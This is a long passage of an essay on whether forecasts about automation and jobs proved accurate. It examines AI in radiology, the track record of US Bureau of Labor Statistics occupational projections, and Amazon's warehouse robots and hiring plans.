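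A more recent estimate is much higher. In December 2025, Langlotz and his colleagues at Stanford reviewed the research and estimated that radiologists spend 66.7 percent of their time performing and interpreting studies, according to Morton's *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* The share is 73 percent when personal time is excluded. Communicating with patients took 0.2 percent, or about one minute in an eight-hour day.

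Some radiologists often see patients, especially interventional radiologists, who use images to guide procedures. For the others, a machine that could read scans without a radiologist would remove most of the job. They might spend the extra time talking to patients and other doctors, but somebody would have to pay them for it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that lists of tasks can explain what happened. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in 2025, Narayanan wrote that he knew of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He suspects that a job seems easy to divide into tasks only to people who don't understand it well. This is a good warning about estimates like the Stanford one, but he may have overrated the tools that hospitals could buy.

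### Narrow tools

Hinton's claim about AI's ability quickly came true for some diseases. In 2017 the AI model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a radiologist has to look for everything that might be wrong. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, Langlotz (2019) noted that one radiology catalogue had nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and things a radiologist might observe. He wrote that AI was good at recognising common diseases but a long way from recognising rare ones.

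The tools on sale in 2025 largely supported his view. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most looked for one finding in one kind of image. About 60 percent dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that had not supplied the test data. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

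This explanation is getting weaker. In September 2026 the FDA cleared software that locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities on chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Its developers built it from a foundation model, a large model that can be adapted to many tasks. The agency has also given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to two products that draft reports. One is Aidoc's chest X-ray software (Imaging Technology News, 2026, in *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*). The other belongs to Harrison.ai, which announced its designation on 27 November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology*, 2026).

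### An earlier assistant

Radiologists had already spent two decades with a tool meant to help them. Computer-aided detection marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) for a radiologist to check. It did well in early trials, and the FDA approved it in 1998. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying about $7 extra for each mammogram read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on roughly 74 percent of US mammograms.

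The benefits didn't appear in ordinary clinics. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a review of other studies, the software led doctors to call back 10 percent more women without detecting more cancers, whereas having a second person read the mammograms led to more cancers being detected and slightly fewer callbacks. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

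The software may even have made some doctors worse at finding cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68 percent. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had missed, probably because doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

As president of RSNA's board, Langlotz told the Washington Post that "a human plus a machine is better than either one alone" and that this had been true since the 1980s, according to Stanford DBDS's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*. It wasn't true of computer-aided detection, which he had called a cautionary tale in a 2019 editorial. The software gave radiologists little help, and they kept their jobs mainly because a doctor still had to read every image.

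False alarms can also use up the time AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* considers a screening programme in which AI replaces one of two human readers. If the programme then called back 5.5 percent of women instead of 3.2 percent, the work of examining them would rise from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years, which is more than the AI would save.

### A trial that cut the reading by 44 percent

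Newer software has done much better, and the best evidence comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that mammograms scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one.

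Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Women in the AI group also had slightly fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 (HealthDay, 2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early analysis of about 80,000 women, false alarms were equally common in both groups, at 1.5 percent. This is much stronger evidence that AI can assist radiologists than anything the profession had in 2017.

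The saving in labour came mostly from removing the second reader. About 90 percent of the mammograms went to a single radiologist, so the average number of readings per mammogram fell by 45 percent, from 2 to 1.1. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so hospitals in the United States could save as much work only by letting AI report some mammograms without a radiologist.

Demand for screening is also unlikely to grow enough to make up for the saving. To keep radiologists as busy as before, a programme would need 79 percent more mammograms (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79). But governments decide which women to invite, and women won't come more often just because reading mammograms takes less work. European programmes are extending the age range, which will add some work, but probably far less than that. The programmes are short of staff, so nobody is talking about layoffs. According to ecancer,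 the trial's researchers gave these shortages as a particular reason to adopt AI.

### Who has to sign the report

American rules still protect radiologists' role in reading scans. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also much harder to get FDA approval for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Developers of autonomous software must show, for example, that it will reject blurred images and images from unfamiliar scanners.

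Liability is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors lead to roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and a faulty program could injure many patients before anyone noticed. Some insurers cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, deals with this risk by promising to compensate clinics for harm the software causes when used as directed.

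Radiologists have helped keep some of these barriers in place. After an FDA workshop on AI, the heads of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) urged the agency to hold off on creating a way to approve autonomous radiology software, which they said was a long way from being as safe as a physician (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They did favour autonomous software for some tasks, such as spotting signs of chronic disease in scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. In February 2026 the ACR supported a proposal to supply certain AI devices only to sites whose main users could interpret the images without them (American College of Radiology, 2026). Such a rule would stop a hospital from giving the software to lower-paid staff who could not read the scan alone.

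These may well be sensible policies, and the history of computer-aided detection is a good argument for them. But they mean that when the profession said AI would not replace radiologists, it was partly forecasting and partly advocating. Translators' associations could only urge clients to value human work, whereas regulators and insurers required it in radiology.

### Were their reasons right?

Langlotz's editorial gives the fullest account of why radiologists expected to keep their jobs. His point about rare diseases was sound and explains a lot about the first ten years. His comparison with airline pilots was apt in a way he may not have intended, because safety rules also keep pilots in the cockpit.

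Langlotz was right about radiologists, but his use of bank tellers as an example was a mistake. In 2017 he showed a graph of tellers and cash machines increasing together, and in 2019 he cited a government projection that the number of tellers would reach 638,000 by 2018. The number had actually been falling for about a decade.

The editorial also doesn't give rising demand for scans as a reason, and it mentions regulation only as something that slowed AI's effect on patients, though these two factors seem to have mattered most. Gans and his co-authors came closer in their book *Prediction Machines*. They thought people would still have to choose images, interpret the machine's output and sometimes overrule it, but that radiologists' future depended on whether they were the best people to do this.

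Langlotz's group at Stanford now estimates that AI could reduce the hours of radiologists' work needed by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Most of the reduction would come from software that drafts reports and from AI that clears normal scans without a radiologist. The group expects growth in imaging to more than offset the reduction, so it considers job losses unlikely for the foreseeable future.

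Projections based on past growth are less reassuring. Total imaging will rise by about 17 percent in five years if it grows at the rate caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, or by about 41 percent if it grows as fast as CT and other cross-sectional scans, which nearly doubled in a decade.

| Work saved by AI in five years | Growth in scans needed to break even | Work left if scans grow 17% (now = 1) | Work left if scans grow 41% (now = 1) |
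|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16% | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| 33% | 49% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 49% | 96% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The group's central estimate implies that radiologists' work shrinks in both cases. Jobs could fall by less than the work does, because some positions are unfilled and radiologists are overworked. AI may also save less time than expected, as it has before. Still, for Langlotz's optimism about jobs to be right, either scanning must grow faster than it has recently or the time saved must be near the bottom of his range.

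### Reading without a radiologist

Some hospital executives want to start replacing radiologists with AI sooner. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. He proposed having AI read scans first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. The head of a smaller Brooklyn hospital system agreed and called the idea a game-changer.

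David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network in Westchester, said at the same event that its AI was better than human readers. When it cleared a woman who was not at high risk, it was wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Screening typically finds five to seven cancers per 1,000 women, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 to 70 times in 10,000, which makes the AI's error rate less impressive than it sounds.

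Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that letting AI read images alone would immediately harm and kill patients. Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both sides have a financial interest, since radiologists are expensive for hospitals and the rules protect radiologists' incomes.

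Europe has gone further. In 2022 the company Oxipit won EU clearance for software that reports on some chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara became the first to win such clearance for breast screening. Its software can report a clearly normal mammogram by itself, but at least one radiologist still reads every other mammogram. A monitoring system returns a clinic to full human reading if the results drift outside set limits.

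About 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so AI triage could greatly reduce the number radiologists have to read. In a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, sending radiologists only those that AI rated high-risk would have cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found (Yao and Chae, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*).

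But Vara's main evidence is a German study of 463,094 women that tested AI alongside two radiologists, not AI alone, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out. Clinics may let AI clear mammograms alone only if national guidelines allow it, and Vara expects no programme to switch immediately.

The prediction that AI would assist radiologists would look wrong if their numbers fell while doctors kept ordering more scans. That probably won't happen in the United States unless Medicare starts paying for scans that no physician has read and malpractice insurers agree to cover them. Because so many positions are open, vacancies would disappear first, then residency places would decline, and layoffs might never be common. Medical students have the most reason to watch for this, because someone who begins a radiology residency in 2027 will finish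 in 2032 or 2033, after the five years in which Langlotz's group expects AI to take over about a third of the work.

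## How accurate have government employment projections been?

People cite bank tellers, translators and radiologists to make a point about machines, so these occupations are a poor guide to how often predictions about jobs come true. The US government's employment projections are the closest thing to a systematic record. They give dates and numbers for hundreds of occupations that nobody cites as examples, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly checks old projections and publishes the results.

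The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first *Occupational Outlook Handbook* in 1949, for veterans and other jobseekers, and its first formal numerical projections in the 1960s, according to the history of its *Employment Projections* programme. Students and career counsellors still use the figures, and policymakers consult them when deciding which training to fund.

The Bureau describes each projection as what would happen under certain assumptions, not as a forecast. The projections are also not claims that automation will help workers, which the Bureau rarely makes. But if it projects stable employment in an occupation that machines are entering, a student will reasonably conclude that the jobs should last, so it is fair to check the projections as if they were forecasts. The Bureau also has less to gain from reassuring people than an employer or a professional body does.

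### From the whole economy to one occupation

*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) describes how the Bureau projects employment in each occupation. The Bureau first projects the population, the proportion of people in the labour force, and GDP. Next, it projects what consumers will buy from each industry and how much the country will import and export. It then uses each industry's projected output and the labour required per unit to estimate how many workers the industry will need. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations. In 2019, for example, 25.8 percent of airline workers were flight attendants, 16.1 percent were pilots or flight engineers, and 13.9 percent were reservation and ticket agents.

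The projected size of an occupation is therefore the sum, over about 300 industries, of

output × labour per unit of output × the occupation's share of the industry's workers

Automation can reduce either of the last two terms. Suppose an airline industry with 500,000 workers grows by 10 percent. If ticket agents keep their 13.9 percent share, their number rises from 69,500 to 76,450. If websites take over much of the booking and the share falls to 10 percent, only 55,000 agents remain, 21 percent fewer than before the industry grew. The Bureau's economists therefore have to project both industry growth and changes in staffing. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, found that staffing was the main source of error.

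The Bureau also assumes full employment in the final year, because it wants to describe long-term trends rather than recessions. The projected total number of jobs therefore depends mostly on how many people are available to work. This means the projections cannot show machines causing mass unemployment, though they can show machines moving work from one occupation to another.

### The 2014–24 projections

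In April 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which checked its projections for 2014 to 2024. The Bureau reported that it got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups. But most groups grow in most decades, and predicting growth for all 22 major groups would have been right 82 percent of the time, because 18 of them grew. The Bureau projected that two major groups would decline, and four did.

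Employment also grew faster than the Bureau projected, by an average of 12.9 percent rather than 6.5 percent. The Bureau attributes the difference to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic. It had also underestimated growth for 1984–95 and 1988–2000, projecting a total of about 15 percent for each period, when employment rose by almost 22 percent. For 2008–18 it overestimated growth, projecting 10.1 percent when the actual figure was 6.6 percent.

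An error in projected total employment matters less to someone comparing careers, so the Bureau also checks its projections of each occupation's share of employment. It compares them with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its present share.

| 2014–24 | Bureau | Naive model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error, major groups | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Total error, detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Major groups on which it was closer | 13 | 9 |
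| Detailed occupations on which it was closer | 475 | 345 |

The total error is the sum of the gaps between projected and actual shares, in percentage points. Each misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation with fewer workers than projected and once in the one with more. An error of 19.6 means that 9.8 percent of jobs, or about 16.7 million of 170 million, were in a different occupation from the one the Bureau had projected. Someone who assumed that each occupation's share would stay the same would have misplaced about 17.9 million, so the Bureau's work on industries, staffing and technology reduced the error by about 7 percent.

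The true margin is probably a little larger. Statisticians occasionally revise their definitions of occupations, which the Bureau acknowledges makes detailed comparisons difficult. These revisions add similar errors to both forecasts and so hide some of the Bureau's advantage. The Bureau also did better with the major groups, where it reduced the error by 17 percent. Still, it was closer than the naive model for only 58 percent of detailed occupations.

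The Bureau's accuracy varied greatly between kinds of work. The naive model assumes no change, so its error for a group equals the actual change in that group's share. The share of office and administrative workers fell by 2.07 percentage points and the Bureau's projection was off by 1.44, so it foresaw less than a third of the decline. It foresaw about two-thirds of the change in production work and nearly all of the change among healthcare practitioners. For managers it did slightly worse than the naive model, which means it expected their share to move a little in the wrong direction. Computers have been automating tasks in office work for longer than in any other kind of work, so the poor result there suggests the projections may be a poor guide to the effects of AI.

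### Telemarketers

Atalay used a different test, measuring how much of the variation in occupations' growth the projections explained. The Bureau's 2010 projections explained 25.6 percent of the variation up to 2019, and its 2000 projections explained 16.3 percent over the following decade. The naive model would explain none, since it predicts no change in any occupation's share. The 25.6 percent result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 and was better than the result for a well-known academic index of automation risk.

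The projections therefore contain information about which occupations will do well. But this test is a weak check on the size of the changes, since a forecaster who predicted exactly half of every actual change would still score 100 percent. This helps explain why the Bureau looks better here than in its own comparison of shares.

Atalay cites telemarketers as an example of a badly wrong projection. In 2010 the Bureau projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 percent over the next decade. By 2019 the number had fallen by almost half.

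The Bureau had done better two years earlier, when it projected that the number of telemarketers would fall 11.1 percent between 2008 and 2018, from about 342,000 to 304,000. Michael Handel reported in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics that the actual number in 2018 was 168,000, a fall of 50.9 percent. The Bureau went from projecting a modest decline to projecting growth while the occupation was collapsing. The recession may explain the reversal. Employment was unusually low in 2010, and the Bureau assumed a return to full employment, which added jobs to many occupations that would not recover them.

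The number of telemarketers fell by 36.6 percent between 1999 and 2009, which should have been a warning. Assuming the same percentage decline from 2008 to 2018 would have produced a projection of about 217,000 telemarketers in 2018, which is 49,000 too high. The Bureau's projection was 136,000 too high.

The Bureau's researchers attributed the earlier losses mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which let people avoid sales calls, so this miss should not be blamed on a failure to foresee AI. The case shows how wrong a projection can be, but not that projections tend to underestimate automation.

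Handel collected figures for 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples. Eight of them illustrate how the projections were wrong and right.

| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
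| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Welders | −16.6% | −2.3% | −0.9% |
| Personal financial advisors | +86.9% | +30.1% | +30.4% |

Expecting the previous decade's trend to repeat would have worked better than the Bureau's method for the first four occupations, but much worse for the other four. The comparison is rough because the 1999–2009 figures come from a survey that leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau seems to do well when a trend slows and badly when a decline continues. It may have been slow to learn from this, since for 2019–29 it projected that employment would fall by only 9.4 percent for programmers and 2.9 percent for ticket agents.

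Total employment in the occupations on Handel's list grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8 percent the Bureau had projected. Handel reasonably takes this as grounds for confidence in projections for large groups of occupations. It is little help to someone choosing a single occupation, because the total was accurate only after large errors for individual occupations cancelled out. For example, the Bureau expected the number of labourers who move freight and stock to fall by 0.8 percent, but it rose by 27.5 percent.

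### Too little change

The most useful check for judging claims that automation would complement workers is the Bureau's comparison of its projections for 1984–95 with the outcomes for 348 occupations. The Bureau had projected growth for all but 16 of the 231 occupations that grew, but a decline for only 37 of the 117 that shrank. Handel's list has a similar pattern. Of the 26 occupations with complete figures for 2008–18, 12 shrank, some only slightly, and the Bureau had projected a decline for four.

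In its 1984–95 projections, the Bureau expected roughly 295 occupations to grow or hold steady, and about 73 percent of them grew. Because 66 percent of all the occupations grew, a favorable projection should have raised a reader's confidence that an occupation would grow by only 7 percentage points. Projections of decline were much more informative. About 70 percent of the occupations that the Bureau expected to decline did so, compared with 34 percent of all occupations. For instance, it projected that the number of stenographers would fall from 172,000 to 101,000, and the actual number in 1995 was 105,000.

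These checks may overstate the Bureau's accuracy somewhat, because it can compare only occupations whose definitions have stayed the same. Carey and Kasunic could examine fewer than half of the 160 occupations in the projections for 1980. Statisticians are more likely to redefine an occupation that technology has transformed, so the checks may miss some of the largest changes.

The Bureau has also underestimated growth. It projected that professional jobs would increase by 24 percent between 1988 and 2000, but they increased by 39.8 percent. Alpert and Auyer describe this as part of a "conservative tilt" that earlier evaluations had also found.

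The Bureau has sometimes projected too little job growth because it overestimated the effect of automation, including in two occupational groups that together employed tens of millions of workers. It projected that employment among operators, fabricators and labourers would rise by 1.1 percent between 1988 and 2000, but it rose by 13.6 percent. The projection was about 2.1 million jobs too low, mainly because of this overestimate. The Bureau had made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when it expected computerised office equipment to hold the growth of clerical jobs to 10.5 percent by 1995. They grew by 20.5 percent.

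Even the Bureau's most accurate projections can be partly luck. It projected that the number of directory assistance operators would fall by 20.6 percent between 1988 and 2000, and the number fell by 20.4 percent. But when Alpert and Auyer kept the Bureau's staffing assumptions and put in the actual size of each industry, the projection missed by 23.6 percent. When they used the actual staffing patterns with the Bureau's projected industry sizes, it missed by 19.2 percent. The Bureau had made two large errors that offset each other, as it also did for bank tellers.

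Heppner's review of the projections, *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (2024), came to a similar conclusion about the Bureau's caution. The Bureau often gets the direction of change right, but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In the most extreme example, it expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23 percent, and the number grew by 553 percent. Some of that growth may be relabelling, because "data scientist" is a fairly new title for work that statisticians and analysts already did. The Bureau also projected that the long decline in secretarial jobs would level off, which Heppner considers hard to justify given the occupation's history and the likely effects of AI.

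A good forecaster should show some of this caution. If projections can explain only a quarter of the variation in growth, the most accurate ones will show changes about half as large as the real ones (√0.256 ≈ 0.51), because the forecaster cannot know which occupations will have the extreme results. If they explain 16.3 percent, as Atalay found for the 2000s, projected changes should be about 40 percent as large as the real ones. In these two cases, real changes would be 2 to 2.5 times as large as projected changes, close to Heppner's factor. The match is only approximate, since Atalay looked at growth rates and Heppner at the overall mix of jobs, but it suggests that the Bureau could not improve its record much just by making bolder projections.

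A more serious fault is that the Bureau publishes a single number for each occupation. Someone who read in 2010 that telemarketing would grow by 7 percent had no way to tell that a fall of almost half was a realistic possibility. Heppner recommends that the Bureau publish ranges and justify any departure from an established trend. The Bureau itself advises readers to pay attention to the direction and relative size of a projected change rather than the precise figure. This is sensible, but the Bureau often gets the direction wrong for occupations that are about to shrink.

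### How the Bureau treats AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its newest projections, for 2025 to 2035, on 27 August 2026. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) summary projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent, or 5.9 million jobs. It projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4 percent, or 752,100, partly because of AI, and that computer and mathematical jobs will grow by 7.3 percent. A year earlier, the Bureau had projected 10.1 percent growth for computer and mathematical jobs. AI may be one reason for the change, since computing was among the fields where the Bureau's research on AI most influenced the projections.

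All these figures assume that productivity and technology will advance in line with past experience, according to the technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections*. The Bureau has considered assuming faster productivity growth because of AI. But its method assumes full employment, so if output per worker rose by the same extra amount in every industry, the Bureau would project a higher GDP and exactly the same number of jobs. Only differences between industries would change the job projections, and the Bureau has no data from which to estimate them.

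Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjust the projections for individual occupations by hand. According to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, they read research, interview experts and consider several kinds of AI, including agents that carry out tasks on their own. They make changes "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence". Most of the adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law.

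Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, show what this meant for the 2023 to 2033 projections. They thought AI would let fewer insurance staff assess more damage from photographs, so the Bureau projected a 4.4 percent fall in the number of claims adjusters. It projected that the number of paralegals would grow by just 1.2 percent. The economists acknowledged that AI was well suited to software developers' work, but thought that cheaper software and the building of AI systems would create enough demand for developers to make up for it, and the Bureau projected growth of 17.9 percent. Bessen makes the same argument about cloth, and it amounts to a complement claim, though the Bureau would not call it one. The economists based their argument on what they knew in June 2024, and AI has become far better at writing software since then.

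They defend their caution with two examples. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were clearly about to replace film, so the Bureau projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, although the historical data did not yet show a decline. In the 2010s, despite much speculation about self-driving vehicles, it did not adjust its projections for truck drivers because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay the technology. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

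The decision about truck drivers was a good one, at least up to 2023. The other example, photographic process workers, is less convincing, because their number fell from 86,300 to 28,800, or by 67 percent, nearly three times the projected decline. The Bureau underestimated this change even though the new technology was already on sale and its purpose was obvious, so it could easily underestimate the effect of AI by as much, since AI's uses are much harder to foresee.

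The Bureau's older mistakes are a better argument for caution. It expected automation to hold back factory and clerical jobs in the 1980s and 1990s, and was wrong by about two million jobs each time. Employers often take years to reorganise work around a new machine, so projections that assumed every impressive demonstration would lead to job losses would probably be less accurate than the Bureau's.

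But this argument depends on technology spreading at roughly its usual speed. The Bureau itself warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much more rapidly than in the past. Because the Bureau requires convincing evidence before it adjusts a projection, the adjustment may also come only after a decline has begun, as happened with tellers. The Bureau issues new projections every year, which helps people who have yet to choose a career but not those who have already trained for one.

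The Bureau of Labor Statistics now also publishes *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which place each occupation in one of four groups, from low to very high. Exposure means roughly how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or speed up, compared with other occupations. The Bureau combined three theoretical measures with records of how people use AI systems made by Anthropic and Microsoft. It says the categories are not forecasts of job growth or decline, and they don't distinguish between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. The theoretical measures also reflect what AI could do no later than mid-2023, so the categories are based partly on information that is more than three years old.

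The Bureau projects a loss of 752,100 office jobs by 2035. If the real change is again two to three times as large as projected, the loss will be between 1.5 and 2.3 million. That is a crude calculation, and it still assumes that AI will be no more disruptive than earlier technologies. The Bureau's projection of 5.9 million additional jobs in the economy as a whole is even weaker evidence about AI. It can't show that AI will leave total employment intact, because the Bureau assumed full employment when making it.

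## Have employers kept their assurances about jobs?

Employers decide how many people to hire, while government economists can only estimate it, so employers' statements about jobs ought to be more reliable than the Bureau's projections. But employers also have stronger reasons to reassure people. A company that expects to need fewer workers in five years still needs its current workers to keep coming to work, and it usually wants to stay on good terms with the towns where it operates.

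Amazon, the second-largest employer in the United States, has said for more than a decade that its warehouse robots help workers, and its workforce has grown as it has added robots. In 2025, however, reporters saw internal plans for its American workforce to stop growing while sales doubled. Amazon could carry out those plans without breaking any public promise.

### Amazon's robots since 2012

In March 2012 Amazon agreed to buy the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million. Kiva's robots carry shelves of goods to workers, who previously walked miles around a warehouse to find items. In Amazon's announcement (2012), Dave Clark, the vice president in charge of its warehouses, described the technology as "another way to improve productivity".

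In late November 2014, Amazon let journalists see the robots up close for the first time, at a warehouse in Tracy, California. Clark said then that Amazon was still adding staff and "no employee has been negatively impacted by Kiva coming on board", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014). He also said the company had automated only the walking. Harley Shaiken, a labour expert at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that this was not much of a guide to the future. Clark had indeed described only the past, but Amazon also said at the time, and again in 2015, that the robots would not replace employees, according to The Seattle Times.

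Amazon then added many jobs. In 2014 the Tracy warehouse had about 1,500 regular workers and 2,500 more for the holidays. An Amazon representative later told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that the company had expected to employ 1,000 people there and now employed over 3,000. Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million. At the end of 2025 the company had about 1,576,000 employees worldwide.

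If Clark meant that warehouse jobs would remain plentiful, he was therefore right for at least eleven years. Michael Pachter, a stock analyst, had told the Los Angeles Times that it was "obvious that humans are going to lose these jobs". He gave no date, but his prediction did not come true at Amazon over the same period.

Amazon has drawn a stronger conclusion from these numbers than they support. Its page of facts about its robots said the company had added about 300,000 full-time jobs since 2012, "disproving the misconception that machines are replacing humans". But only 26 of its 175 warehouses had robots at the time, so most of the new jobs could have been in buildings without any. Ten years after buying Kiva, Amazon reported that it had more than 520,000 of the robots and had added over a million jobs. Much of that hiring came during the pandemic, when online shopping surged. Employment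 can rise for years while a machine is in use for reasons that have little to do with the machine, as it did for bank tellers in the 1970s.

### The plan to stop adding workers

In October 2025 the New York Times published *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, based on interviews and internal documents. It reported that executives told Amazon's board in 2024 that they hoped robots would let the company avoid adding to its American workforce in the coming years, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Amazon would otherwise hire more than 600,000 people. The automation team also aimed to avoid more than 160,000 hires by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item.

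If sales double and the workforce stays at 1.2 million, each item will need half as much labour as before. Without the robots, Amazon would apparently need about 1.8 million American workers. Automation would therefore make the workforce a third smaller than it would otherwise have been, but the current workforce would not shrink, because the half a million jobs in the headline are mostly ones that do not yet exist.

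Amazon opened its most advanced warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024. With a thousand robots, it needed a quarter fewer workers in its first year than it would have needed without automation, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. Automation also created better jobs there, as Amazon has always said it would, but few employees have them. More than 160 of the 2,000 employees are robotics technicians, who earn at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary hourly workers start at $19.50. Amazon planned to copy the design in about 40 other buildings by the end of 2027.

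Existing workers have more to fear at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, where Amazon is refitting a five-year-old warehouse with about 4,000 employees. An internal analysis projected that the warehouse would process 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, which would cut labour per item by up to about 36 percent. Amazon planned to shrink the workforce through attrition rather than layoffs.

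The reporters also found a 28-year-old man living near the warehouse who had passed the first screening for a job there. The final appointment had no free slots, and he had not seen an opening in five months, even with a program that refreshed Amazon's hiring page every ten seconds. He can't know whether the robots were the reason, but if they were, counts of layoffs won't include him because he was never hired.

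Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and gave the view of one group inside the company. It said that the final number of workers at Stone Mountain could change and that some refitted warehouses would employ more people than before. Udit Madan, who runs its worldwide operations, said Amazon had long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as in new rural delivery depots. This is possible and has happened before, but the target the executives gave the board covered the whole American workforce, so it should already allow for jobs created elsewhere in the country.

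Some evidence suggests that the change had begun before the documents came out. The average Amazon warehouse employed fewer people than at any time in 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited by Fortune (2025). This is partly because Amazon has opened many small delivery stations, which never needed large staffs, so the average probably exaggerates the effect of robots.

When people ask about automation, Amazon often talks about its holiday hiring. Clark mentioned 80,000 seasonal workers in 2014, and a spokeswoman mentioned 250,000 in 2025. *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires as the rest of retail pulls back* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company announced a record of more than 300,000 in October 2026. These figures are easy to check but are weak evidence about permanent jobs. Amazon declined to say how many of the 250,000 would be permanent. According to the documents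 on Stone Mountain, the refitted warehouse was expected to rely more on temporary workers, so the robots might even increase seasonal hiring.

### Why a growing company can belong to a shrinking industry

Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to make 100 units. One buys robots that cut the labour needed for each unit by 30 percent. It lowers its price and takes half of its rival's customers.

| | Units before | Workers before | Units after | Workers after |
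|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 100 | 100 | 150 | 105 |
| Rival | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Both firms | 200 | 200 | 200 | 155 |

The firm with robots can truthfully announce that it has automated and added jobs, even though its industry has lost more than a fifth of its workers, with all of the losses at a firm that bought no robots.

Something like this seems to have happened in French manufacturing. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 firms between 2010 and 2015 and identified buyers of industrial robots from customs records, tax files and robot suppliers' client lists. Only 598 firms had bought robots, but they were mostly large and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment.

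Over the five years, total hours worked rose by 10.9 percent at firms that adopted robots, compared with similar firms in the same industry and area. The value these firms added to their materials rose by about 20 percent, so output grew faster than hours. Production workers became a smaller share of their staff. Giving larger firms more weight reduces the gain in hours to about 5 percent.

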